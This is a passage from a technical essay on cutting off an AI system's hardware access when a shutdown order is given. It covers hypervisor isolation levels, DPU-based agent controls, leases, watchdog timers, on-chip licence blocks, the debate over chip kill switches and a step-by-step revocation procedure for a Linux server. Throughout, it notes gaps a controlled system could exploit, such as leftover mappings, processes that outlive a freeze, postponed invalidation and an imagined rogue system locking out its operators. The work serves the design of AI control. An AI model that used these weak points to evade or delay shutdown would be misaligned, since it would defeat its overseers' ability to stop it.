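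After closing the ports, the operator still has to deal with any in-flight operations on the GPU. *Guillotine* describes six levels of isolation, and only the last three cut the power.

| Level | What changes | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports, and the hypervisor checks its requests | Nothing |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more of the model's activity | Changing the settings |
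| Severed | The model cannot use any port, but its cores stay powered so the hypervisor can examine them | Reopening the ports |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnecting the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | Replacing the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical means destroys the machines and the infrastructure around them | Building a replacement |

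Seven administrators control the level through a separate console. Three of them can agree to tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to get its ports back. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, since with four on its side the other three could still order one. The drawback is that any three administrators can shut the model down and, by withholding their votes, keep it down. This is acceptable for a system that could be very dangerous, but a hospital that depended on the model might want a different rule.

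The hypervisor can also tighten the level without waiting for the console, but can never relax it. It includes a misbehaviour detector, which raises an alarm if it finds, for example, unexpected data in the model's memory. *Guillotine* does not specify how the detector would recognise misbehaviour, though it suggests several existing methods. This is a large gap for catching a model that hides its intentions, but it matters less for a shutdown order, because somebody has already decided that the model must stop.

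The console and the hypervisor cores exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving it.

Before loading a model, the console checks that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine. When the hypervisor contacts another computer, it identifies itself with a certificate, which signals that the other computer may be communicating with a dangerous model. The hypervisor refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to stop models from improving each other. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require the riskiest models to run on such machines, provide for in-person inspections, and reduce liability for companies that comply.

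The largest models run across many machines, and it is unclear how they could do so if each machine's hypervisor refused connections from the others. The operator could put a whole group of machines under a single hypervisor, but that hypervisor would be a much larger system to build and check.

*Guillotine* proposes a design but reports no working system or speed measurements, so it does not establish how long cutting off access would take on a real machine. The design would also need new processors, because the separation depends on model cores lacking wires that ordinary chips have.

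### NVIDIA Sentry

A server owner can already buy a weaker form of this separation, in which the controlling software runs on a different processor from the agent. NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference design for this in September 2026, after several AI companies had reported agents breaking out of test environments. One part, OpenShell, is software that restricts the agent on the processor where the agent runs. The other, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory.

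Sentry works out-of-band, meaning over hardware and connections that the controlled system cannot reach. In the reference design, agents run on one set of processors and the AI model runs on accelerators elsewhere. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the DPU sits on the agent machine's only path to the model. A program on the DPU checks the agent's traffic against the operator's rules and decides whether to pass it on. A second program reads the agent machine's memory from outside, so Sentry does not have to rely on what the agent reports about itself.

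An operator with a shutdown order can change the rules so that the agent can no longer reach the model. The agent then cannot get new decisions from the model, whatever programs or passwords it still has. The agent's software may keep running, but without the model that was planning its actions.

A related NVIDIA design, BlueField Astra, covers more of the server's network. According to NVIDIA, the DPU has a dedicated connection to each of the server's other network cards and controls all network traffic in and out, including traffic on the separate network that joins accelerators in different machines. The customer's software can use these cards to move data but cannot change their settings. The operator can therefore cut off the server's network from one place, even when a single customer runs the server directly, without a hypervisor.

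These designs control networks, so they do not stop activity that stays inside a machine. A script the agent has already started can keep running on the local processor, and so could a small model stored there. Data from a camera plugged directly into the server does not pass through the DPU. The accelerators may also finish their in-flight operations, and in large NVIDIA systems they can still exchange data over NVLink. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* sensibly describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch, despite the headline.

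NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines and stops an agent "in milliseconds" when it tries to leave its software boundary. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* attribute the figure to the company, not to their own tests. An operator would need to know what period the figure covers. It might start when the agent first does something wrong or only when Sentry detects it, and it might end when the DPU blocks the next message or when the agent's last running task ends.

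Help Net Security also reports NVIDIA's claim that a product from the software company ServiceNow lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. This is closer to what a shutdown order requires than NVIDIA's claim of milliseconds. It is slower, probably because the instruction has to travel from a management system to several separate controls. Seconds may be the better figure to plan with, though it also comes from the vendor.

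The speed of the cutoff also depends on whether the DPU acts alone. The technical note *vera bluefield 4 stx* explains that the DPU's security software can either refuse a request itself or notify an outside security system, which then has to act. If the operator has set it up to notify, access continues until the outside system, or the person reading its alerts, responds.

Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that controls them. It also leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour. As with Guillotine's detector, recognition matters less once a person has ordered the shutdown. Depending on one supplier matters even then, because a flaw in a component that both processors share could affect both the agent's machine and its controller. Sentry also needs particular hardware, according to Help Net Security's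 *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, so it does not help an operator whose existing servers lack it.

### What mediation costs

Direct access became common because checking takes time. Looking up a table entry is fast, however, and Levy thought capability systems were probably not inherently slower than ordinary virtual memory, since both use small, fast memories to avoid repeated lookups.

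Having software handle each event slows the machine more. *ELI* (Gordon and colleagues, 2012) studied virtual machines that drove their network and storage devices directly but whose interrupts still went through the hypervisor. Removing the hypervisor from the interrupt path improved throughput and latency by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and the virtual machines reached 97 to 100 per cent of the speed of a machine without a hypervisor. Mediating the interrupts alone had therefore slowed the virtual machines substantially. The tests involved heavy input and output, so a program that spends most of its time computing would have lost less speed.

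The IOMMU can also slow transfers, even though it checks them in hardware. Malka and colleagues (2015) reported in *rIOMMU* that IOMMU protection could cut the throughput of such workloads by up to a factor of ten. The main cause is changing the mappings and removing the stored copies, which a network driver may do for every packet. Many systems save time by leaving old copies in place for a while. Malka and colleagues proposed a simpler table for devices that use memory in a predictable order, and estimated that it would reach 77 to 100 per cent of the unprotected speed.

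An AI accelerator usually puts less strain on the IOMMU than a fast network card, because a program can set up large areas of memory once and use them for hours. Some direct evidence comes from gVirt, a system built by Tian, Dong and Cowperthwaite (2014), in which virtual machines used the performance-critical parts of a GPU directly while the hypervisor intercepted privileged operations. It reached up to 95 per cent of native speed. That was the best case, on an older Intel graphics processor doing graphics work, so the figure is only a rough guide to a modern AI server.

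None of these experiments tested a design like Guillotine, in which a separate core has to handle every request to a GPU. A simple calculation gives some idea of what matters. Suppose the check takes 10 microseconds and the GPU waits for it before each command. If a command runs for one millisecond, the share of time lost is

$$\frac{10}{1000 + 10} \approx 1\%.$$

If the hypervisor takes 10 microseconds to check each command and each command runs for only 10 microseconds, the GPU spends half its time waiting. The hypervisor could hide most of this delay by checking later commands while the GPU works on earlier ones, but one hypervisor core could still pass at most 100,000 commands a second. Programs that group their work into fewer, longer commands would slow down much less.

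Vendors' figures are hard to compare with these. NVIDIA claims that the BlueField-4 enforces rules on network and file access at up to 800 gigabits per second. That is the speed with the checks in place, so it does not show how much they slow the machine. Help Net Security reports another NVIDIA claim, that running Sentry on the DPU can increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20 per cent. This could be true if the checks would otherwise run on the main processor, but then the figure compares two ways of checking and is little guide to how much checking itself slows a system.

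An operator may not need the slowest kind of mediation, which inspects every request, to carry out a shutdown order. Guillotine inspects each request because it is also meant to catch misbehaviour while the model is working. An operator who only needs to end access can let the AI system use mappings directly, as long as the operator controls those mappings and can remove them all at once. The AI system then runs at close to full speed until the order comes, but the operator loses the record of individual requests, which would have helped to show the system's last requests to its devices before the cutoff.

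### One point of failure

A serious objection to revoking all access through one component is that a fault in that component can defeat all revocation. The component might crash or fail to carry out the order, or an intruder might take it over. It might also cut off access without an order, which could stop a whole business. If each device had its own control, one fault would usually leave most of the controls working.

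Designers can make the component fail closed, so that access ends if the component fails or stops responding. Guillotine takes the machine offline if the heartbeat stops, and restarts it into the offline state if the hypervisor detects an internal error. This works well for crashes and broken cables. It does not help if the component keeps sending its heartbeat but no longer blocks anything, as could happen after a programming error or a successful attack. It also makes unwanted shutdowns more frequent, because faults trigger them. For a machine that moves, losing power suddenly may be more dangerous than continuing for a few seconds.

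Another reply is to keep the component small enough to prove correct. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved mathematically that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the work took around 20 person-years, including the tools and methods developed along the way. *Guillotine* cites this proof, and a similar one for a hypervisor called mC2, as evidence that its own hypervisor could be proved correct. That hypervisor could also be simpler than most because it does not have to share a processor between guests.

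A proof of this kind would remove many errors that an attacker might exploit, and it is the best reason to prefer one small component to many large ones. But it covers only what the specification describes. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works correctly and that devices do not use DMA to overwrite the kernel. Redell had earlier treated hardware reliability, physical security, user identification and staff trustworthiness as problems separate from his own subject, and noted that a failure in any of them could undermine the whole protection system.

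Commercial products are also much larger than this. Sentry's gateway is built on Envoy, a general-purpose network proxy with many times more code than seL4. NVIDIA uses hardware to separate the gateway from the agent, which is valuable, but the gateway's code can still have bugs, and it has to read traffic that the agent writes.

A second, independent way to cut access covers failures that neither of these replies can prevent. Suppose each method fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both methods fail once in ten thousand attempts. But if one in ten failures has a cause that affects both, such as a stolen administrator password, both fail about once in a thousand attempts. Shared causes then account for nearly all of the remaining risk, and making either method more reliable by itself would do little about them.

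The independence of the cuts therefore deserves more attention than their number. Guillotine's physical switches are a reasonable second cut because they disconnect cables, and a fault in the hypervisor's memory checks would not prevent that. They are less independent if the same console operates both cuts. On an ordinary server, an operator might use the DPU or the IOMMU for the first cut and a remotely controlled power switch for the second. The power switch should have its own login, network connection and power supply. If its commands travel through the DPU, a failed DPU could block both cuts.

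## Access that lapses unless it is renewed

A second way of cutting off access, even one well separated from the first, works only if the shutdown command reaches it. If the cable to the power switch breaks before the shutdown order comes, the switch stays on and the AI system keeps its hardware. The command can also fail to arrive because the network is down, or because the server is in another company's building and nobody there answers the telephone. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece against the AI Kill Switch Act, describes an imagined rogue system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

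The operator can grant access as a lease, which ends after a limited time or amount of use unless someone renews it. To carry out a shutdown order, the operator stops renewing the lease. This doesn't depend on a command getting through, and access also ends if the link breaks. Guillotine's heartbeat works this way.

### Leases on files

The idea comes from file servers. The Morning Paper's *Leases* (2014) credits Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) with introducing it to distributed systems. In the 1989 paper, a workstation keeps its own copy of a file to avoid fetching it every time, and the server has to make sure that nobody uses the copy after the file has changed. The server gives the workstation a lease of perhaps 10 seconds, during which it won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network has failed, the server waits for the lease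 to run out and then changes the file without needing a reply, because the workstation's right to use its copy has ended.

Gray and Cheriton contrasted this with the Andrew file system, whose later version in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notice could not get through, a workstation might keep using an old copy for up to ten minutes, until it next checked with the server. An operator who relies on an "off" command has much the same problem if the command does not get through, and often there is no regular check to limit the delay.

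Leases also help when records are missing. A file server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it granted, but if it has stored the longest term, it can wait that long for all of them to expire. An operator with an incomplete inventory can do the same. If every device refuses requests without a current lease, and no lease lasts more than a minute, even access that nobody recorded will end within a minute after renewals stop.

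Gray and Cheriton assume that each workstation checks its own leases and stops using a copy when the lease expires. An AI system might not do this, so a mediation point has to check the leases, using a clock that the AI system cannot set. Expiry must also end access already in use, including open descriptors and mappings.

### Watchdog timers

Many servers already contain a hardware watchdog timer, a simple device that counts down and is reset every few seconds by a program on the machine. If the software hangs, the resets stop, the count reaches zero, and the timer restarts the machine.

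For a watchdog timer to enforce a shutdown order, its reset signal should come from the operator's controller over an out-of-band connection, in a form that no program on the machine can produce. An ordinary watchdog does not help, because the machine's own software resets it and may still be working when the order arrives. When the timer expires, it should keep the machine off until a person restores it, since a restart may start the agent again. Software can disable some watchdogs, so the operator should lock the timer if the hardware allows it.

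### How long access can last

The longest time from the order to the loss of access is

$$T = t_{\text{stop}} + L + \varepsilon + t_{\text{enforce}},$$

where $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time it takes to stop renewals, $L$ is the length of the lease, $\varepsilon$ is the clock error and $t_{\text{enforce}}$ is the time it takes to cut access once the lease has expired. If the operator stops renewals immediately, the lease lasts 60 seconds, the clocks may disagree by 1 second and enforcement takes 2 seconds, then

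$$T = 0 + 60 + 1 + 2 = 63\ \text{seconds}.$$

This assumes the controller renewed the lease just before the order came. If it renews every 20 seconds, the lease will have 40 to 60 seconds left, so access will usually end sooner. The operator should still plan for 63 seconds.

The most optimistic of these assumptions is that renewals stop immediately. If the operator needs ten minutes to find the person who can stop them, the total rises to 663 seconds, and halving the lease would shorten it by only 30 seconds.

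Gray and Cheriton point out that clock errors cause trouble only when the clock on the side granting the lease runs fast or the clock on the side holding it runs slow. A slow clock in the server holding the lease would keep access open after the operator believed it had ended, while a fast one would end access early. If each renewal specifies how long the lease lasts, the two clocks only have to run at nearly the same rate and can show different times of day. A clock that runs slow by 100 parts per million loses 6 milliseconds over a 60-second lease, but about a minute over a week.

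Network delays can also extend a lease. If the server starts counting down the lease when a renewal arrives, and the network delays that renewal by five minutes, access lasts five minutes longer than the operator calculated. To prevent this, the server can start counting when it sends its renewal request and accept only a reply to that request, so that a delay shortens its access.

Leases can be short without adding much load. Using a record of file activity from workstations in their laboratory, Gray and Cheriton estimated that 10-second leases would put a load on the file server within 5 per cent of the load from leases that never expired. Device leases should also add little load, because the load depends on how often the servers renew, not on how many commands their accelerators run. Ten thousand servers that each renew every 10 seconds send 1,000 requests a second, which one ordinary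 machine can probably handle.

### False alarms

A server cannot distinguish renewals that the operator has stopped from renewals that the network has lost. If it cuts access too readily, it will interrupt legitimate work.

Suppose the controller sends each server a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and a server cuts access after three misses in a row. This is roughly a 30-second lease. If the network loses 0.1 per cent of heartbeats, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. Each server expects 8,640 heartbeats a day, so 10,000 servers would have

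$$10{,}000 \times 8{,}640 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.086\ \text{false trips a day},$$

or about one every 12 days.

If servers tripped after two missed renewals, there would be about 86 false trips a day, compared with one about every 32 years if they waited for four. Waiting for a fourth miss seems worthwhile because it adds only 10 seconds to the worst-case delay.

Network losses are rarely independent. Suppose each network switch connects 40 servers and fails for a few minutes once a year. With 250 switches, that would cause 10,000 false trips a year, compared with about 32 from independent losses. Waiting for a fourth missed heartbeat would prevent almost none of the trips caused by switch failures. A fault in the controller, or an attacker who blocked the heartbeats, could trip every server at once.

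The harm from an accidental lapse depends on the work. In a large training run, accelerators in different servers exchange results constantly, so one accidental lapse may stop the whole run until the operator restarts it from a saved copy. Some machines that move become dangerous when their access lapses, so they need a different response to a missed renewal.

An operator can reduce false trips by sending heartbeats over two networks that share no equipment and letting a server keep its access if either heartbeat arrives. If both heartbeats come from the same controller, the operator can still stop renewals just as quickly. A second controller would also protect against a fault in the first, but access would continue until the operator stopped both.

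### Petrie's security blocks

Leases can also operate inside an accelerator. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing data one way or another. Renewal works as follows:

1. A security block generates a nonce, a random number for use only once. The chip sends it to whoever authorises its use, probably through the chip's owner.
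2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce, and sends the licence back.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, the block increases its usage allowance by a set amount.
4. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation.
5. At zero, the block halts, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

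The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A block accepts only a licence for its current number, the nonce, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one is about $10^{-25}$.

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as NVIDIA's H100, would take up

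$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of the chip. This is a calculation from published circuit sizes, as the design exists only on paper. Petrie expects that it would take years to design and make such chips, and longer for them to replace the ones already in use.

The design is aimed mainly at people who steal chips or divert them to places where their use is not authorised. A thief can keep a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, where no "off" signal will reach it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a licence that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The thousands of blocks also protect against theft and diversion, because someone who tampers with the chip would have to defeat most of them without damaging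 the logic they control.

The design is less suitable for emergencies. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work. With a three-day licence, the worst-case delay would be about 4,000 times as long as the 63 seconds above. It could be even longer because the allowance counts operations, not time. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed would take 30 days to use up a three-day licence, and an idle chip would keep its allowance for as long as it had power. The authoriser could therefore know how much computing the AI system had left, but not when its access would end.

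Shorter licences would require many more signatures. Suppose there are 10,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and every accelerator has 10,000 blocks. Each round of renewals would then require 800 million licences. Daily renewal would take about 9,000 signatures a second, and renewal every minute would take about 13 million a second. Changing the design so that one signature could cover many blocks would reduce these numbers.

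Each licence applies to a chip rather than a particular AI system, so refusing one stops everyone who uses that chip. It also doesn't cut off access to other hardware, such as a camera. Petrie suggests that later versions could license specific model weights.

Other proposals also focus on controlling who can use chips over days or months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button" for governments. An operator who controls the building can cut access faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging particular servers, or the whole data centre, as forms of emergency shutdown.

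### A switch that waits for a signal

In Forzani's (2026) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, the chip instead runs normally until a trusted monitor outside the AI system sends it a 64-byte trigger. A module on the chip scans data going to memory for this trigger, at a point invisible to the operating system and the AI model. The module checks the trigger with a secret key and uses a counter to reject copies of earlier triggers. If the trigger is genuine, the module disables or slows the chip's computing.

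Forzani built the module into detailed circuit descriptions of two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, it recognised genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between its states. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond on a data-centre GPU running at 1.4 gigahertz. Forzani estimates that the module would occupy less than one millionth of a GPU's area. Petrie's blocks would occupy about 5,000 times as much area, because there are thousands of them and each must check signatures.

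The switch takes a microsecond to act once the trigger arrives, but if the trigger never arrives, the chip keeps running. The switch is therefore unsuitable for a stolen chip, but it could be useful to an operator who controls the trigger's path to the chip. The operator could combine it with a lease, so that the trigger would normally stop the chip almost at once, and if something blocked the trigger, the lease would still end access within 63 seconds.

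Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences, but found that a statistical test could detect them. An operator should not assume the AI system will miss the signal.

A chip could also slow down before it stops. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on a model of NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Adding delay to the chip's main shared cache, a fast memory that holds recently used data, slowed the calculations for generating text by 80 per cent but slowed those for reading a prompt by only 3 per cent. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt reading more than text generation, so an operator would need both controls. Changes took up to about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, which is 57 microseconds at the modelled clock speed, although the paper gives 50 milliseconds.

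Slowing an accelerator before cutting off access could make false alarms less disruptive. A server might slow its accelerators after three missed heartbeats and cut access only after six. A network fault of 40 seconds would then slow the work without stopping it. Slowing the accelerator does not satisfy a shutdown order, however, because the AI system still has access to it.

### The dispute over kill switches in chips

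NVIDIA, which makes many of these accelerators, opposes building such switches into chips. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. The US government was considering a Chip Security Act that would have required an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded by stating the company's opposition in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

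Reber argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do great harm. Good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can shut a system down, whereas a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. Because the switch is part of the hardware, it would also be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", which Reber compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

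His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government read them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. The comparison is imperfect because an off-switch can stop a chip without revealing any data, but both give a central body keys that would be very valuable to a thief.

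NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because Chinese customers are unlikely to buy chips that the US government can switch off. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

Reber accepts optional software features that the user controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone, so one reply is to give the keys to the chip's owner. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, makes a similar argument for software that checks a chip's location, and quotes NVIDIA's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits NVIDIA's first word, "optional", which matters if a law would require the feature. The group also stresses that its proposal could not disable a chip. Still, an off-switch whose keys the owner holds would largely answer the complaint about user control. It would suit an operator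 who wants to be able to stop its own AI system, but it would not stop an owner who refused to comply with a shutdown order.

Another reply is Petrie's proposal that several independent parties should have to cooperate to issue a licence. If there were five parties and any three could sign, a thief would need three keys, and two parties couldn't shut the chips down by refusing to sign. But an emergency shutdown would also need three parties to refuse. Petrie and colleagues suggest further limiting the authorities' power by letting chips without a licence do some approved kinds of work. If one of those uses turned out to be dangerous, the approval would be hard to withdraw.

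Because the chip has thousands of separate blocks, breaking one would not unlock it. However, this redundancy does not prevent the chip from stopping when it should not, and may make that more likely, because every block controls something essential. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting during the chip's life, 10,000 blocks would stop about one chip in a hundred. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control the risk.

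These replies leave two parts of NVIDIA's objection unanswered. The first is that any central licensing service can fail or be attacked, and every chip that depends on it would then stop when its licence ran out. Petrie recommends backup keys and long licences, but long licences also make the design slow to cut off access in an emergency. The second is that Petrie's public keys are built into the circuits, so if someone stole the matching private keys, the authoriser could not give existing chips new public keys. Using different keys for different batches would reduce the number of chips affected but would not fix them.

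An operator can avoid most of these problems by enforcing leases in equipment it owns, such as a DPU or a power switch. The operator can then replace a stolen key or fix a fault, and nobody outside the organisation can shut it down by withholding a licence. But the operator could also turn the leases off, so they offer little protection if it decides to ignore the order.

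## Cutting access on one server, step by step

The 63-second example allowed 2 seconds to enforce an expired lease. On an ordinary server, enforcement takes several steps, and some can take far longer than 2 seconds if a driver or device malfunctions. The steps are the same whether a lease has expired or someone has typed a command.

The table gives them in order for a Linux server with a PCIe accelerator.

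| Step | What the operator does | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new grants | Removes permissions from the device files and disables anything that could restart the agent | A new process appears with the device open |
| 2. Stop the code that issues commands | Freezes or kills the agent's processes, or pauses its virtual machine | A process keeps running, or hangs inside the kernel |
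| 3. Remove register mappings | Ends the processes that hold them, or has the driver withdraw them | A process's memory map still lists the device |
| 4. Stop the device from starting transfers | Turns off the device's permission to send requests over PCIe | The permission reads as "on" again |
| 5. Delete IOMMU mappings and invalidate copies | Detaches the device and leaves it in a domain that blocks all access | The invalidation times out; if the kernel has only postponed it, nothing shows |
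| 6. Deal with in-flight operations | Waits briefly for transfers to finish and aborts the rest | The device still reports unfinished requests |
| 7. Reset the device | Orders a reset of that device alone | Every register reads as all ones |
| 8. Disconnect the link or power, if any step has failed | Disables the device's PCIe port, or cuts the server's power out-of-band | The device still answers, or the server still draws power |

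The order of these steps matters because a program can use any access it still has to regain access the operator has removed. For example, a program that can still open the accelerator can get a new mapping after the operator deletes the old one, and a program that can still write to the accelerator's registers can queue new work as fast as the old work finishes.

Windows lets a GPU's pending work finish before changing the IOMMU mappings, because someone still wants the results. After a shutdown order, no one needs the results, so the operator can delete the mappings first and deal with unfinished computations afterwards.

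### Stopping the programs

Programs that already have the device files open keep their access after the first step. Changing Linux's rules about which devices a container (an isolated group of processes) may use doesn't cut off these programs either. The operator finds them by listing the processes that still have the device open after the permissions are removed.

Freezing grants first also prevents a race between granting and revoking access. *dma-buf: Use revoke mechanism to invalidate shared buffers* (2026) fixed a small race of this kind in the Linux code that lets devices share memory, where a device could attach to a buffer while its owner was revoking it.

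Linux can keep a program and everything it starts in a control group, and can freeze or kill the whole group with one command. The script in the camera example could miss a process that started after the script had made its list, and using a control group avoids this. The recorder would normally be in the agent's group, since child processes stay in their parent's group. But if the agent had asked a system service to start the recorder, the recorder would be in the service's group and would keep running after the agent's group was frozen.

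Freezing the processes preserves their memory for investigators. A frozen process cannot write to the accelerator's registers, but it keeps its register mappings and can use them again if someone unfreezes it. Linux has no general command for removing a register mapping from a live process. Some drivers can withdraw their own mappings, but in most cases the operator has to kill the process. An operator who wants the memory can freeze the processes, carry on with the later steps, and kill the processes after copying their memory.

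Either command may take effect late on a process that is waiting inside the kernel, a state Linux marks "D" in its process list. The process runs none of its own instructions while it waits, but it keeps its descriptors and mappings.

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator should act from the host rather than rely on the guest to release the device. Red Hat's bug report *gpu device cannot be hot-unplugged, if nvidia gpu driver is installed* describes a tester's attempts to remove an NVIDIA A100 from a guest. Each time, the guest reported that it would power off the card's slot in five seconds, but NVIDIA's driver then reported a "non-zero usage count", meaning that something was still using the card, and the card remained attached. When the tester tried to reboot the guest, the reboot was still stuck after 614 seconds. Removal worked if the guest did not have NVIDIA's driver.

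The report does not identify what was using the card. One possibility is nvidia-persistenced, a background program that NVIDIA (2025) describes in its *Secure AI Operations Guide*. It sleeps while holding a reference to the GPU, which stops the driver from dismantling the GPU's state when other programs stop using it. NVIDIA recommends running it, but an operator who kills the agent on such a machine should not expect the driver to shut down the GPU.

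The operator can end the whole virtual machine from the host without any action by the guest driver. This discards the guest's memory, so the operator should pause the machine instead if investigators want a copy of the memory.

The camera needs a shorter procedure. The server's USB controller performs DMA for the camera and every other device plugged into it, so cutting off the controller might also disconnect a keyboard or a disk. Linux lets an administrator withdraw authorisation from the camera alone, which detaches it from its driver. The recorder's next request should then fail, even though the recorder opened the camera hours earlier.

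### Stopping the device's own transfers

A PCIe device has a bus master enable bit that allows it to send read and write requests. With the bit off, the device cannot start a DMA transfer to the server's memory or to another PCIe device, including direct transfers that might bypass the IOMMU because ACS is off. The port above the device has a similar bit that controls whether it passes such requests upwards, so an operator who is concerned that the device may ignore its own bit can turn off both.

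The accelerator can still compute and exchange data over NVLink after bus mastering is turned off. The driver can also turn bus mastering back on, and might do so automatically when trying to recover a stalled accelerator. The operator should read the bus mastering bit again after the driver has released the device.

Deleting the IOMMU's entries adds a barrier that does not depend on the device's own settings. Microsoft says there is currently no way to disable the IOMMU for a GPU on Windows once it is on, so this barrier is hard to remove by accident. Microsoft also warns that drivers should delete the mappings to their memory before releasing it. Otherwise, Windows may give that memory to another program while the device can still reach it.

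Some accelerators and network cards store translations themselves, using a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services. The device gets a translation from the IOMMU once, stores it, and marks its later requests as already translated. The IOMMU lets these requests through without looking up the address again. To withdraw such a translation, the kernel has to send the device a command to discard it and wait for the device to confirm.

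A device that has hung may never confirm the invalidation. The usual sign is an invalidation timeout in the kernel log, sometimes with a processor core stuck waiting. The operator then cannot assume that deleting the mappings has had any effect on that device, and should leave bus mastering off and disconnect the link. An operator worried about this can disable the feature when setting up the server, though this reduces speed somewhat.

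### What postponed invalidation can cost

The kernel may also postpone invalidation to save time. In Linux's lazy mode, the kernel deletes a mapping from the IOMMU's tables at once but adds its address to a queue. It removes the stored copies in a batch when the queue fills up or a timer runs out. The timer is normally 10 milliseconds, but the Linux source also has a one-second setting for some systems on which each invalidation is slow, so an operator should check the version in use.

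A 16-lane link of the fifth PCIe generation carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. In 10 milliseconds, a device can therefore move up to

$$64 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per second} \times 0.010\ \text{seconds} = 640\ \text{megabytes}$$

through mappings that the kernel has already deleted.

This is an upper limit on the data moved. The amount of memory exposed is often much smaller, because the device can use only addresses whose translations are still stored. If each translation covers 4 kilobytes, as is common, reaching 640 different megabytes of memory would take 156,250 stored translations, probably far more than an IOMMU can hold. With 2-megabyte translations, about 305 would be enough.

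More seriously, the kernel may already have given that memory to another program, whose data the device could then read or overwrite. The log doesn't reveal this, because a transfer that uses a stored copy looks like any other successful transfer. Once invalidation is complete, the IOMMU reports a fault when the device tries to use a deleted address. Such faults after a cut are mildly reassuring, since they mean the IOMMU is blocking the device's continued attempts.

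Linux postpones invalidation only for devices that its own drivers operate. When a virtual machine or program drives a device directly through VFIO, the kernel completes the invalidation before it releases the memory. Operators can also start Linux in strict mode, which always invalidates immediately. Strict mode slows machines most when they change their mappings often.

The order of the steps matters more than the choice of mode. If an operator deletes the mappings first and then takes three seconds to type the command that turns off bus mastering, the device can still use any path that the IOMMU does not check during that time. At full speed, it can transfer 192 gigabytes. If the operator turns off bus mastering first, the device cannot start new transfers, and a 10-millisecond delay in invalidation makes almost no difference.

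### Transfers and computations still in flight

Requests that the accelerator sent over PCIe before the cut usually finish or time out within a fraction of a second. A computation inside the accelerator may continue for hours, because none of the steps so far stops it.

The device reports whether it has requests outstanding, so the operator can watch until none remain. If the operator deletes the IOMMU's mappings while requests are in transit, those requests fail, which causes further errors on some machines. Pausing for a few milliseconds between turning off bus mastering and deleting the mappings avoids most of these failures. Any longer wait should come after the deletion, when the device can no longer reach memory.

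There is little reason to wait for a running computation to finish, because no one entitled to its results has any use for them. The operator can abort it through the driver, if the driver still responds, or by resetting the device.

### Buffers that devices share

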